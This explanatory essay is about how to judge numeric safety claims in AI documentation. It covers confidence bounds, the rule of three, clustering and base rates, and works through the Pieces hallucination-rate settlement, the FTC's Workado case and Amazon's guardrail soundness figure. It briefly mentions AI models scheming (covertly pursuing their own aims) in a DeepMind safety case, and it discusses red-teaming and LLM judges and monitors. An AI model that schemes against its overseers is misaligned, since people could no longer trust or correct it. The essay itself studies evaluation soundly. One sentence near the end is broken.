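# Judging numeric safety guarantees in AI documentation and frameworks

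## What a numeric safety claim says and what can support it

A numeric safety claim is a published statement that gives a number for how often, how far or with what probability a system fails or stays safe. Companies that sell AI products publish such numbers in advertisements and technical documentation, laboratories that train large models publish them with each release, and independent researchers publish them with software frameworks for AI agents, programs that let a model take actions such as running code or sending email. Regulators and customers treat the numbers as evidence, often without knowing how they were produced.

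Most of the tools for interpreting numeric safety claims are older than the AI systems those claims describe. Argument theory provides a way to separate a claim from its support, and medical statisticians worked out decades ago what a surgeon can conclude about the risk of an operation that has not yet gone wrong.

### The parts of a numeric claim

Suppose a company writes: "Our agent fails in under 0.1% of cases." Nearly every word needs unpacking.

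The event that "fails" refers to could be a wrong answer, a crash, a harmful action, or only a harmful action that a customer complained about. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from APIsec Research Labs, shows how much the definition matters in red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. A stricter scorer, who counts borderline responses as harmful, gets a higher harm rate from the same model. The rate also depends on the testers' methods and prompts, so Kaur treats it as a property of the whole test, not of the model alone.

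Someone also has to decide whether a failure occurred, and developers often use other language models for this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged the same 1,000 items, and their mistakes overlapped so heavily that the panel was worth about two independent votes. That figure applies only to those judges and that set of language questions, and another panel might do better. Judges also have to check the places where a failure would show up. If an agent deletes the wrong file and nobody checks the folder, the test will record a success. Medical reviewers face a similar problem when they read that "no serious adverse effects were seen". According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, they should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

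A failure rate also depends on its denominator, the set of cases over which the company counts. Ten failures in 20,000 actions is a rate of 0.05%. If those actions made up 1,000 tasks and each failure spoiled a different task, 1% of tasks failed, and both figures are correct. Specialists also get the denominator wrong. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controls for AI agents, describes a checker that was tested on 209 deliberately broken items and 62 sound ones, and accepted none of the broken ones. Only a broken item can be falsely accepted, so the denominator is 209 and the data support an upper limit of 1.8% on the false acceptance rate. An earlier version of the paper divided by all 271 items and gave a limit of 1.4%, but an outside review of the methods caught the mistake.

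Laboratories also use different denominators, so their results can't be compared directly. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) lists several published results: OpenAI's concerns repeated runs at one task, Anthropic's counts tasks with thirty attempts at each, and Google's counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. A "0%" reported without a denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero events, since 4 failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

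A safety claim about "our agent" is ambiguous because a product can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results. Of those, only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers can call, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one the company tested. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a safety number from the start of that period would describe a different model from the one offered under that name at the end.

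The word "cases" leaves the conditions of use unspecified. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, advises calculating them in different ways. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to the test's. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic, and real attackers might write prompts much closer to the test sets. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts that would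 settle the question.

Last, "under 0.1%" might be any of four kinds of number, and the advertisement's wording would be the same for each. The company may have seen 3 failures in 4,000 cases, which gives an observed rate of 0.075%. It may have seen none in 3,000 and calculated a confidence bound, a limit that a sample supports at a stated level of confidence. It may have set 0.1% as a target in its engineering requirements and not yet tested it. Or a mathematician may have derived the figure from assumptions about how the agent works.

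### Claim, evidence and warrant

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a layout for everyday arguments that fits numeric claims well. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, describe it as an exchange in which a challenger keeps asking questions until the support for the claim is explicit. The example below applies the layout to the invented advertisement.

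| Element | Challenger's question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | | The agent fails in under 0.1% of cases |
| Data | "What have you got to go on?" | 3,000 test tasks with no failure |
| Warrant | "How do you get there?" | A clean run of 3,000 tasks, drawn at random from real use, entitles one to conclude that the rate is below 0.1% |
| Qualifier | | With 95% confidence |
| Backing | "Why do you think that?" | The statistical calculation, and records of how the company drew the tasks |
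| Rebuttal | | Unless the tasks were near-copies of one another, or the product has changed since the test |

Writers on AI assurance usually say "evidence" where Toulmin said "data". The warrant is the reason this evidence supports this claim, and authors tend to leave it out because it seems obvious to them. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explicitly asks for it in *Annexe 5*, which says the role of an argument is to provide the warrant that connects a claimed property with a body of evidence.

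Even careful safety work often omits the explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. Google DeepMind published an argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found evidence attached directly to claims without an explanation of the connection. They also found that the argument lacked precise definitions of "severe harm" and other central terms.

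### Model cards, system cards and safety cases

Numeric claims about large models mostly appear in three kinds of document.

A model card is a structured description of a trained model's capabilities, limitations and test results. The format grew out of "datasheets" that recorded a dataset's origin and purpose. Cards vary widely in length and candour. Among the cards Abraham and Bucknall read, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives changes in refusal rates and safety scores since the previous version, and xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

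A system card also covers the safeguards around the model, such as the filters that screen requests and the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is forty pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than two hundred. This wider scope makes it harder to tell what a given number describes. Anthropic reported some of its dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal versions, including versions with the safeguards removed. That is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but the resulting figure does not describe the product that customers use.

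*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases for machines built to a fixed specification. Lee and colleagues list problems that arise with large AI models: developers discover a model's abilities after training it, testers often have no settled right answer to score against, and a supplier may update the model without asking the company that wrote the case. Most safety cases are arguments in words, though some researchers try to put a probability on the conclusion.

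### From a count of failures to a bound on the rate

The standard model for a failure rate is the binomial distribution, in which each of n trials fails independently with the same unknown probability p. If k trials fail, the observed rate is k/n. The true rate p could be higher or lower, and a confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the most widely used exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence, its upper limit U is the failure rate at which a result as low as the observed one would be a 2.5% fluke, and its lower limit L is the rate at which a result as high would be:

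P(k or fewer failures, if p = U) = 0.025

P(k or more failures, if p = L) = 0.025

"Exact" means that intervals made this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that rate is. Approximate intervals, such as the Wilson score interval, are narrower on average, but for some true rates they can contain the rate in fewer than 95% of samples.

For example, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, and Kaur calculates the exact interval as 0.33% to 3.09%. The top of the range is about nine times the bottom, which is normal when failures are few.

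The same arithmetic applies to the invented advertisement. Three failures in 4,000 cases is a rate of 0.075%, which is below the advertised 0.1%. Only the upper side matters for a claim of the form "under 0.1%", so the whole 5% allowance can go there, giving a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.19%. Because that bound is above 0.1%, the sample does not support the claim as a statement about the agent's real failure rate.

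When no trial fails, the calculation collapses to one line. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations, and recommends it for samples above 30. For smaller samples, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is easy enough to use. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, a test with no false alarms in 20 cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of 13.9%.

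The rule also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without a failure as enough to bound a rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%. It cautions that "a bound is not a measurement". The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, and the test cannot show this. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed for a 0.1% bound from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

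Different methods give slightly different upper limits for the same record of no failures. The rule of three is a one-sided bound, while Thulin's two-sided interval has an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n) when there are no failures, or about 3.7/n. The Wilson interval's upper limit is about 3.84/n. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes a permission checker for AI agents that wrongly allowed none of 1,360 forbidden inputs. For that result, the three methods give 0.22%, 0.27% and 0.28%, a difference too small to matter.

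A clean test result is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur calculates the difference for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has only a 0.5% chance of completing the test without an incident, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%. In Kaur's view, critics who call safety benchmarks worthless are therefore wrong about common harms but right to worry about rare catastrophic ones. The largest of the eight test suites in the paper has 2,100 items, too few to rule out harm rates below about 0.14%.

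### Why repeats and near-copies do not count in full

All these formulas assume independent trials, but AI tests routinely violate that assumption. A tester might sample five answers to one prompt, or fill each of forty templates with twenty-five different names. If the model does well on one trial in such a group, it will probably do well on the others, so the later trials add less information than the first.

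Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For 3,000 prompts built from 120 templates with 25 variants each, a modest correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample size of about 880. The rule of three then gives a bound of 0.34%, compared with 0.1% from the raw count. If the variants of a template always succeed or fail together, the test has only 120 effective trials and the bound is 2.5%. The bound from the raw count is certainly too low, but Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is a rough shortcut, and that a proper analysis models the clustering directly.

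Repeating the same item soon stops adding much information. As the number of repeats grows, the item's effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of one item by the same model carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) shows that different prompts within widely used benchmarks also depend on one another, so counting each as a separate trial overstates the sample size.

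The Claude 2 figures have this difficulty. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses when it reported 4 failures. Users receive responses, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate the failure rate per response. Anthropic did mention that about half of the sampled responses failed in one of the four cases, which is an example of clustering.

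Skilled human testing is a harder case still. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has by Kaur's count run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or a fresh random seed. (Dependence also matters between the components of a system, when someone multiplies their separate reliabilities.)

*ZeroGate* correctly states that its 0.28% limit does not establish an error rate for the checker in real use, because the researchers wrote the 1,360 test inputs themselves and many of the inputs resemble each other.

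### Detectors, base rates and precision

Many safety numbers describe a detector, such as a filter that flags harmful requests or a guardrail that passes or blocks a model's answers. A detector can miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and a single percentage cannot describe both errors. A confusion matrix shows all four combinations of what the detector decided and what was true.

A hypothetical filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It receives 100,000 requests in two settings.

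| | 10,000 harmful requests | 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged (true positives) | 9,000 | 90 |
| Harmful and missed (false negatives) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged (false positives) | 900 | 999 |
| Harmless and passed (true negatives) | 89,100 | 98,901 |
| Recall: share of harmful requests flagged | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate: share of harmless requests flagged | 1% | 1% |
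| Precision: share of flags that are right | 90.9% | 8.3% |

The filter has the same recall and false positive rate in both columns, but its precision falls from 91% to 8% because the base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive, is much lower in the second setting. Harmless requests there outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, so the 1% of harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful requests it catches. A developer who tests on a set that is half harmful and half harmless will therefore measure a higher precision than any customer with ordinary traffic will get. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because the filter is right on 99.0% of requests in the second setting, while a filter that flagged nothing would be right on 99.9%.

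It helps to check what "positive" means in a false positive rate. For a guardrail that certifies answers as correct, a positive is a certified answer, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it certifies. Someone who receives a certified answer needs a different figure, the share of certified answers that are incorrect, which also depends on how many of the answers the guardrail checked were incorrect.

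*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) applies base rates and the rule of three to the case of one author's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a serious genetic disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000. The test was new and had screened 13,000 newborns before her without a positive result. Its observed false positive rate was therefore zero, and if that was the true rate, she certainly had the disorder. If the true rate was instead 3 in 13,000, the upper bound from the rule of three, the chance that she had it was 1.7%. The test's record could not narrow the range between 1.7% and 100%. The authors reached an estimate of 5.3% only by adding outside judgement about how often such tests err. Follow-up tests showed that she was healthy, so her result was the test's first false positive.

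### What a theorem adds, and what it assumes

Some safety numbers come from proofs. Such a result is a conditional guarantee. It holds for every system that meets the theorem's assumptions, but the proof cannot establish that a particular product meets them. Unlike a measurement, which concerns one system in one test, a theorem has no sampling error, and a computer can often check its proof line by line.

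A company might prove that its agent can never delete a customer's records, provided that every command passes through a filter and the filter recognises every deletion command. If the company then adds a plug-in that writes straight to the database, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the product. To apply the guarantee to the real system, the company needs evidence that nothing bypasses the filter. That evidence usually comes from inspection and testing, so it is less certain than a proof. If the theorem shows that the failure probability is at most B when the assumptions hold, the real system's failure probability is at most B plus the probability that they do not hold. For example, if the proved bound is one in a million but testing shows only that the chance of an assumption failing is at most 0.1%, the company can support a claim of about 0.1%.

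The rule of three is itself a conditional guarantee, because it bounds the failure rate only on cases like those in the sample. Kaur shows how far off the bound can be in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only on one type of request, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test finds no failures and the bound is correct for the test's mix of requests, but the product fails nearly every time. Ruling this out requires an assumption that links the test's mix to the mix in real use. A company that quotes the bound for its customers has made that assumption, even if it never stated it.

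Good theoretical work states its conditions and what would overturn them. Kaur proves that, for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of 100,000 prompts that finds no harm shifts the odds by less than a factor of two towards a rate half as high. Kaur assumes that the trials are approximately independent, and says the proof would no longer hold if someone discovered a way of adapting prompts to the model's replies that exposed rare harms in far fewer trials.

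A theorem can also be true and apply to the product but still be useless. For example, a proof that an agent's failure probability is at most 1 holds for every agent, because no probability exceeds 1. However difficult its proof, such a bound is vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing.

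## A hospital note-writer advertised as erring less than once in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads a hospital patient's electronic record and summarizes the patient's condition and treatment for the staff. Such software sometimes hallucinates, adding statements that the record doesn't support, and a false statement about a drug or a symptom can lead to the wrong treatment. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, when the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over those figures, at least four major hospitals in the state were using the product.

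The two figures are equal, since 0.001% is one in 100,000. If "critical" and "severe" were different grades of error, the worse grade should have been rarer. Both figures are upper limits, so both could still be true, but a buyer could not tell whether Pieces had measured two error rates or one rate under two names.

The advertised rate had also fallen a hundredfold in three months. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries, for more than 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. In November, in *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock* (2023), the company reported two million summaries and an "observed" rate below 0.001%. The August announcement also gives its rate as "<.001", which equals 0.1%, so the two figures differ only by a percent sign. The "1 per 100,000" in the advertising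 suggests that Pieces did mean the lower rate, but the company did not explain in either announcement what had improved. By September 2024 it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In 5.4 million summaries, the August limit would allow up to 5,400 severe errors and the November limit up to 54.

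### How many summaries someone would have to check

By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, and find no severe errors, to show with 95% confidence that the severe error rate was below 1 in 100,000. That was 15% of all the summaries the product had written by November 2023. If the product really had improved since August, only the second million summaries would count as evidence, and Pieces would have needed to check 30% of them.

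The word "observed" makes the claim easier to satisfy. If a company checks 500 summaries and finds no severe error, its observed rate is 0%, so a claim of less than 0.001% would be literally true. But the upper bound from that sample is 0.6%, or 600 times the advertised limit. Pieces did not say in either announcement how many summaries it had checked, so a reader can't tell whether it was 500 or 500,000.

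Checking on the necessary scale takes a lot of time. Clinical Trials Arena reported on a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel in which a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary. At that pace, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. Mendel sells software that detects hallucinations, so it has an interest in showing that manual checking is slow. A reviewer who looked only for dangerous errors would be quicker, but even at five minutes per summary, the job would take 25,000 hours.

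### Errors that the screening misses

After the settlement, a Pieces spokesperson described to Healthcare Dive how the company reduces that labour. It picks summaries at random, and a second, "adversarial" AI system compares each one with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews and corrects the flagged summaries.

Random selection is the right way to start, and automatic screening could make 300,000 checks affordable. But under this procedure the physician reads only the summaries the second system flags, so a summary with a severe error it misses counts as clean. If the system catches half of the severe errors, the measured rate will be half the true rate, and the company will need 600,000 clean summaries to support its claim. The two systems may also share blind spots, as the nine judging models in the previous section did.

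If physicians read 3,000 unflagged summaries and found no severe errors, they would show only that the rate of severe errors among unflagged summaries is below 0.1%, which is a hundred times the advertised limit. It would take less work for the company to insert 300 severe errors into real summaries and count how many the system flags. If the system flagged them all, then by the rule of three its miss rate would be below 1%, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. Pieces did not give Healthcare Dive a miss rate.

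Pieces also didn't specify whether it counted errors before or after the physician fixed them. A count taken afterwards would leave out all the severe errors that the screening caught, however often the software made them.

It is also unclear which version of the product the rate described. In the November announcement, Pieces said it was moving to Amazon's AI services and promised software tailored to each hospital unit, specialty or even physician. A single rate would average over all these versions, and Pieces did not say whether it measured the rate before or after the move.

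Pieces also told customers that its contracts guaranteed low rates of severe hallucination. Such a guarantee gives the seller a reason to be careful and may settle who pays when someone discovers a failure. It is weak evidence of how often failures happen, since a company can sign one without measuring anything.

### How the definition of "severe" changes the rate

A good reason to grade errors by severity is that a plain count treats serious and harmless errors alike. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a summary that wrongly records that a patient was vomiting, which is serious because it could change the patient's care. If the summary instead wrongly records that the patient's wife was vomiting, the error will probably do no harm.

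Whoever decides how severe an error must be to count also has a great deal of control over the reported error rate. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a hospital trial in which physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted summaries. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm or death. The error rate is therefore 12%, 1% or 0%, depending on whether an error means any potential for harm, likely moderate harm or likely severe harm. The 0% is the least informative of the three, because a sample of 100 could contain no severe cases even if the true rate were about 3%.

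In two studies of AI-written clinical documents, counting only major hallucinations cut the rate roughly in half. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 1.47% of the sentences contained a hallucination, and 44% of those hallucinations were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment. That puts the rate of major hallucinations at about 0.65%. A Japanese hospital that also graded hallucinations as minor or major, in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, classed 10 of 19 as major. A fall from around 1% to 0.001% would need something more, such as a far better product, a much narrower definition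 or a check that misses most errors. Pieces' published figures are compatible with any of these.

Whether an error rate is per sentence or per summary, and whether it includes omissions, mat
 as much as severity. Asgari and colleagues count errors per sentence, which gives a much lower rate than counting per summary. If 1.47% of sentences are wrong and the errors fall independently, about 36% of 30-sentence notes contain at least one. In the August announcement, Pieces' chief executive spoke of errors per summary, but the "1 per 100,000" in the Attorney General's account has no unit. A rate that counts only hallucinations also leaves out omissions, which Asgari and colleagues found more than twice as common, at 3.45%. Omitting a penicillin allergy from a summary can injure a patient just as inventing a prescription can.

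Pieces has argued that no industry-wide system exists for grading hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that it spent several years building its own. The first point seems fair. As late as 2026, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues) described structured methods for assessing these risks as limited. Without a shared standard, "severe" means only what the company defines it to mean, so a buyer needs to see that definition. Abridge, which also makes software that writes clinical notes, has published its definitions in its internal guidelines, which grade each unsupported statement as major, moderate or minimal and separately record how far the conversation with the patient supports it.

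### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said an investigation "found" that Pieces had made deceptive claims. The next paragraph more cautiously calls the metrics "likely inaccurate" and says they "may have deceived" hospitals. This is one party's account, and no court ruled on whether the advertised rate was false. The settlement came out of an investigation, and Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, had to correct a headline that implied a lawsuit.

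Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had reported its rate accurately. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) describes the company's objections to the announcement. Pieces pointed out that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and concerns only how it reported hallucination rates. It also argued that there was no evidence of any risk to the public.

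Outsiders can't settle the dispute because they don't know why the state doubted the company's number after seeing the evidence. According to Pieces, the state conducted an interview and received extensive documents on the grading system, the calculations and the supporting evidence. The Attorney General's announcement contains no error rate to compare with the company's, and the office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated.

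The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* defines as a written undertaking that the state files with a district court for approval. Pieces paid nothing, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the consumer-protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, Fox reports, it can hire an independent auditor to measure or substantiate the product's performance. It must also tell present and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses. The terms last five years, but Pieces may ask to end them after one.

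The product kept growing after the settlement. MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Ohio, chose Pieces as its AI platform in April 2025. Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million documents by that September, when Smarter Technologies bought the company and launched a combined product with the promise that "every note is accurate". Taken literally, that is a stronger claim than one severe error in 100,000, and the announcement includes no error rate.

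### Workado and the duty to hold evidence first

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case in which it published more of its reasoning. Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold subscriptions to a tool for distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text, but that testing showed about 53% accuracy on non-academic text.

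The complaint attributes the gap to the model's training data. According to the FTC, Workado sold mainly to advertisers, marketers and students, but the model's developers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had not built or trained the model, and CyberScoop reports that the company took it from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado never tested whether the tool would be as accurate on the marketing text its customers usually submitted.

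A larger test on abstracts would not have helped. If the tool had classified 98% of 10,000 abstracts correctly, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 97.7% to 98.3%, but it would still describe only abstracts. The company lacked a warrant, a reason to think that results on scholarly abstracts carry over to blog posts and sales copy. It could have tested the tool on a random sample of its customers' own submissions, or limited the advertisement to academic text.

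The FTC's 53% needs the same scrutiny as the 98%. An FTC official compared the tool to a coin toss, but the complaint's figure is recall, the share of AI-generated text that the tool correctly identified. Recall doesn't measure how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing, which a coin toss would do half the time. A tool that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be right 76.5% of the time on an evenly mixed set, much better than chance. The coin comparison may therefore be wrong, but the FTC's case still holds because 76.5% is far below 98%.

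Under the legal test, the FTC can challenge a number without proving it false. It alleged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company had not substantiated it "at the time the representation was made". An advertiser must therefore have competent and reliable evidence before it publishes a figure, and a company that guesses has broken the rule even if later tests confirm the guess.

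The order requires Workado's evidence to be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". The FTC's analysis specifies no sample size or confidence level, but each word has a natural meaning for a measured rate. Quantity is the number of independent cases. Quality includes whether those cases resemble real use and whether the checkers catch the errors. Timeliness means that the company tested the version it now sells. For the Pieces claim, the quantity requirement alone would call for hundreds of thousands of checked summaries. However, Texas acted under its own consumer-protection law, and its settlement does not use this wording.

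The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law, so the Workado allegations, like those in Texas, are not a court's findings. The resulting order is still binding. The commissioners approved it on August 28, 2025, according to FKKS's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, and each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's April announcement. Workado must keep the evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work and post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. Pieces, by contrast, can keep its method private if it hires an auditor.

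## Amazon's 99% figure for checking AI answers with formal logic

In August 2025, the month the FTC approved its order against Workado, Amazon also advertised an accuracy figure close to 100%. The figure was for Automated Reasoning checks, a guardrail built by its cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The guardrail compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as a bank's lending rules. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations.

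The 99% figure presumably comes from a test, since it allows one error in a hundred and a proof has no error rate. Yet AWS has presented the product as an alternative to testing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) gives the figure in the same sentence as "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". The wording "up to" 99% weakens the claim further because, read literally, it rules out only an accuracy above 99%, and a product that was right 42% of the time would satisfy it.

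### From a written policy to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the product works and how they tested it. Nearly all of them work at AWS. They shorten the product's name to ARc.

The customer uploads a policy document. A language model translates it, passage by passage, into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic. For example, "The admission fee in the low season is 75% of the regular admission fee" becomes a rule of the form "if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee". The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The customer can inspect the rules, test them on sample questions and correct them.

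When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts the answer takes for granted) and a conclusion. The translations are then compared by a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. Each premise-and-conclusion pair gets a confidence score equal to the share of translations that imply it. By default, ARc requires all three translations to agree and otherwise reports that the translation is ambiguous.

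If the translations agree, the solver tests the conclusion C against the policy rules M and the premises P. The three main verdicts are:

- Valid: M and P together imply C.
- Invalid: M and P together imply that C is false.
- Satisfiable: M and P leave open whether C is true.

ARc returns "Valid" when the solver shows that no situation exists in which M and P hold but C fails. Its other verdicts, none of which count as approval, include ones for premises that contradict the policy and for text that is too complex or that it can't translate.

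An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at $0.60 each, in blocks of five, and use them as dollars for up to half of the final admission fee, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough.

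| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash + $9 for credits = $32.125 |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

If she buys 15 credits, she can get in with six cents to spare. ARc returned "Satisfiable" and gave one scenario in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't. Two of Anthropic's 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer. Both considered the credits but ruled them out because of the smaller discount, without calculating the total. An and colleagues chose the example to show their system at its best, but it does show the kind of mistake that a language model can make and a solver avoids.

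### Soundness in logic and soundness as a rate

Logicians call a proof system sound if everything it proves really does follow from the premises. A single false theorem makes the system unsound. An and colleagues took the word from logic but use it for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

Amazon set a target of at least 99%, so a checker can meet it while approving some incorrect answers. In formal logic, such a checker would not be considered sound.

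Including correct answers in the denominator makes the score look better than a false positive rate would. The early version of *Bounded Loops* made this mistake, but An and colleagues chose the denominator on purpose. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of questions a day, and want to know how likely any given question is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable for a chatbot's operator, but an employee who has just seen "Valid" on the screen needs the precision instead.

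### The counts behind 99.4%

An and colleagues based their main test on ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents with answers labelled by people. They made incorrect answers out of correct ones by deleting a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The new set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve, including 14 answers to questions that the documents can't answer. ARc checked each of the 563 answers three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

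| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |

All the scores follow from these four counts. The last two columns give the scores of two imaginary checkers that ignore the content of the answers.

| Measure | Calculation for ARc | ARc | Approves nothing | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% | 100% | 67.0% |
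| False positive rate | 10/558 | 1.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | 169/179 | 94.4% | undefined | 67.0% |
| Recall | 169/1,131 | 14.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 717/1,689 | 42.5% | 33.0% | 67.0% |

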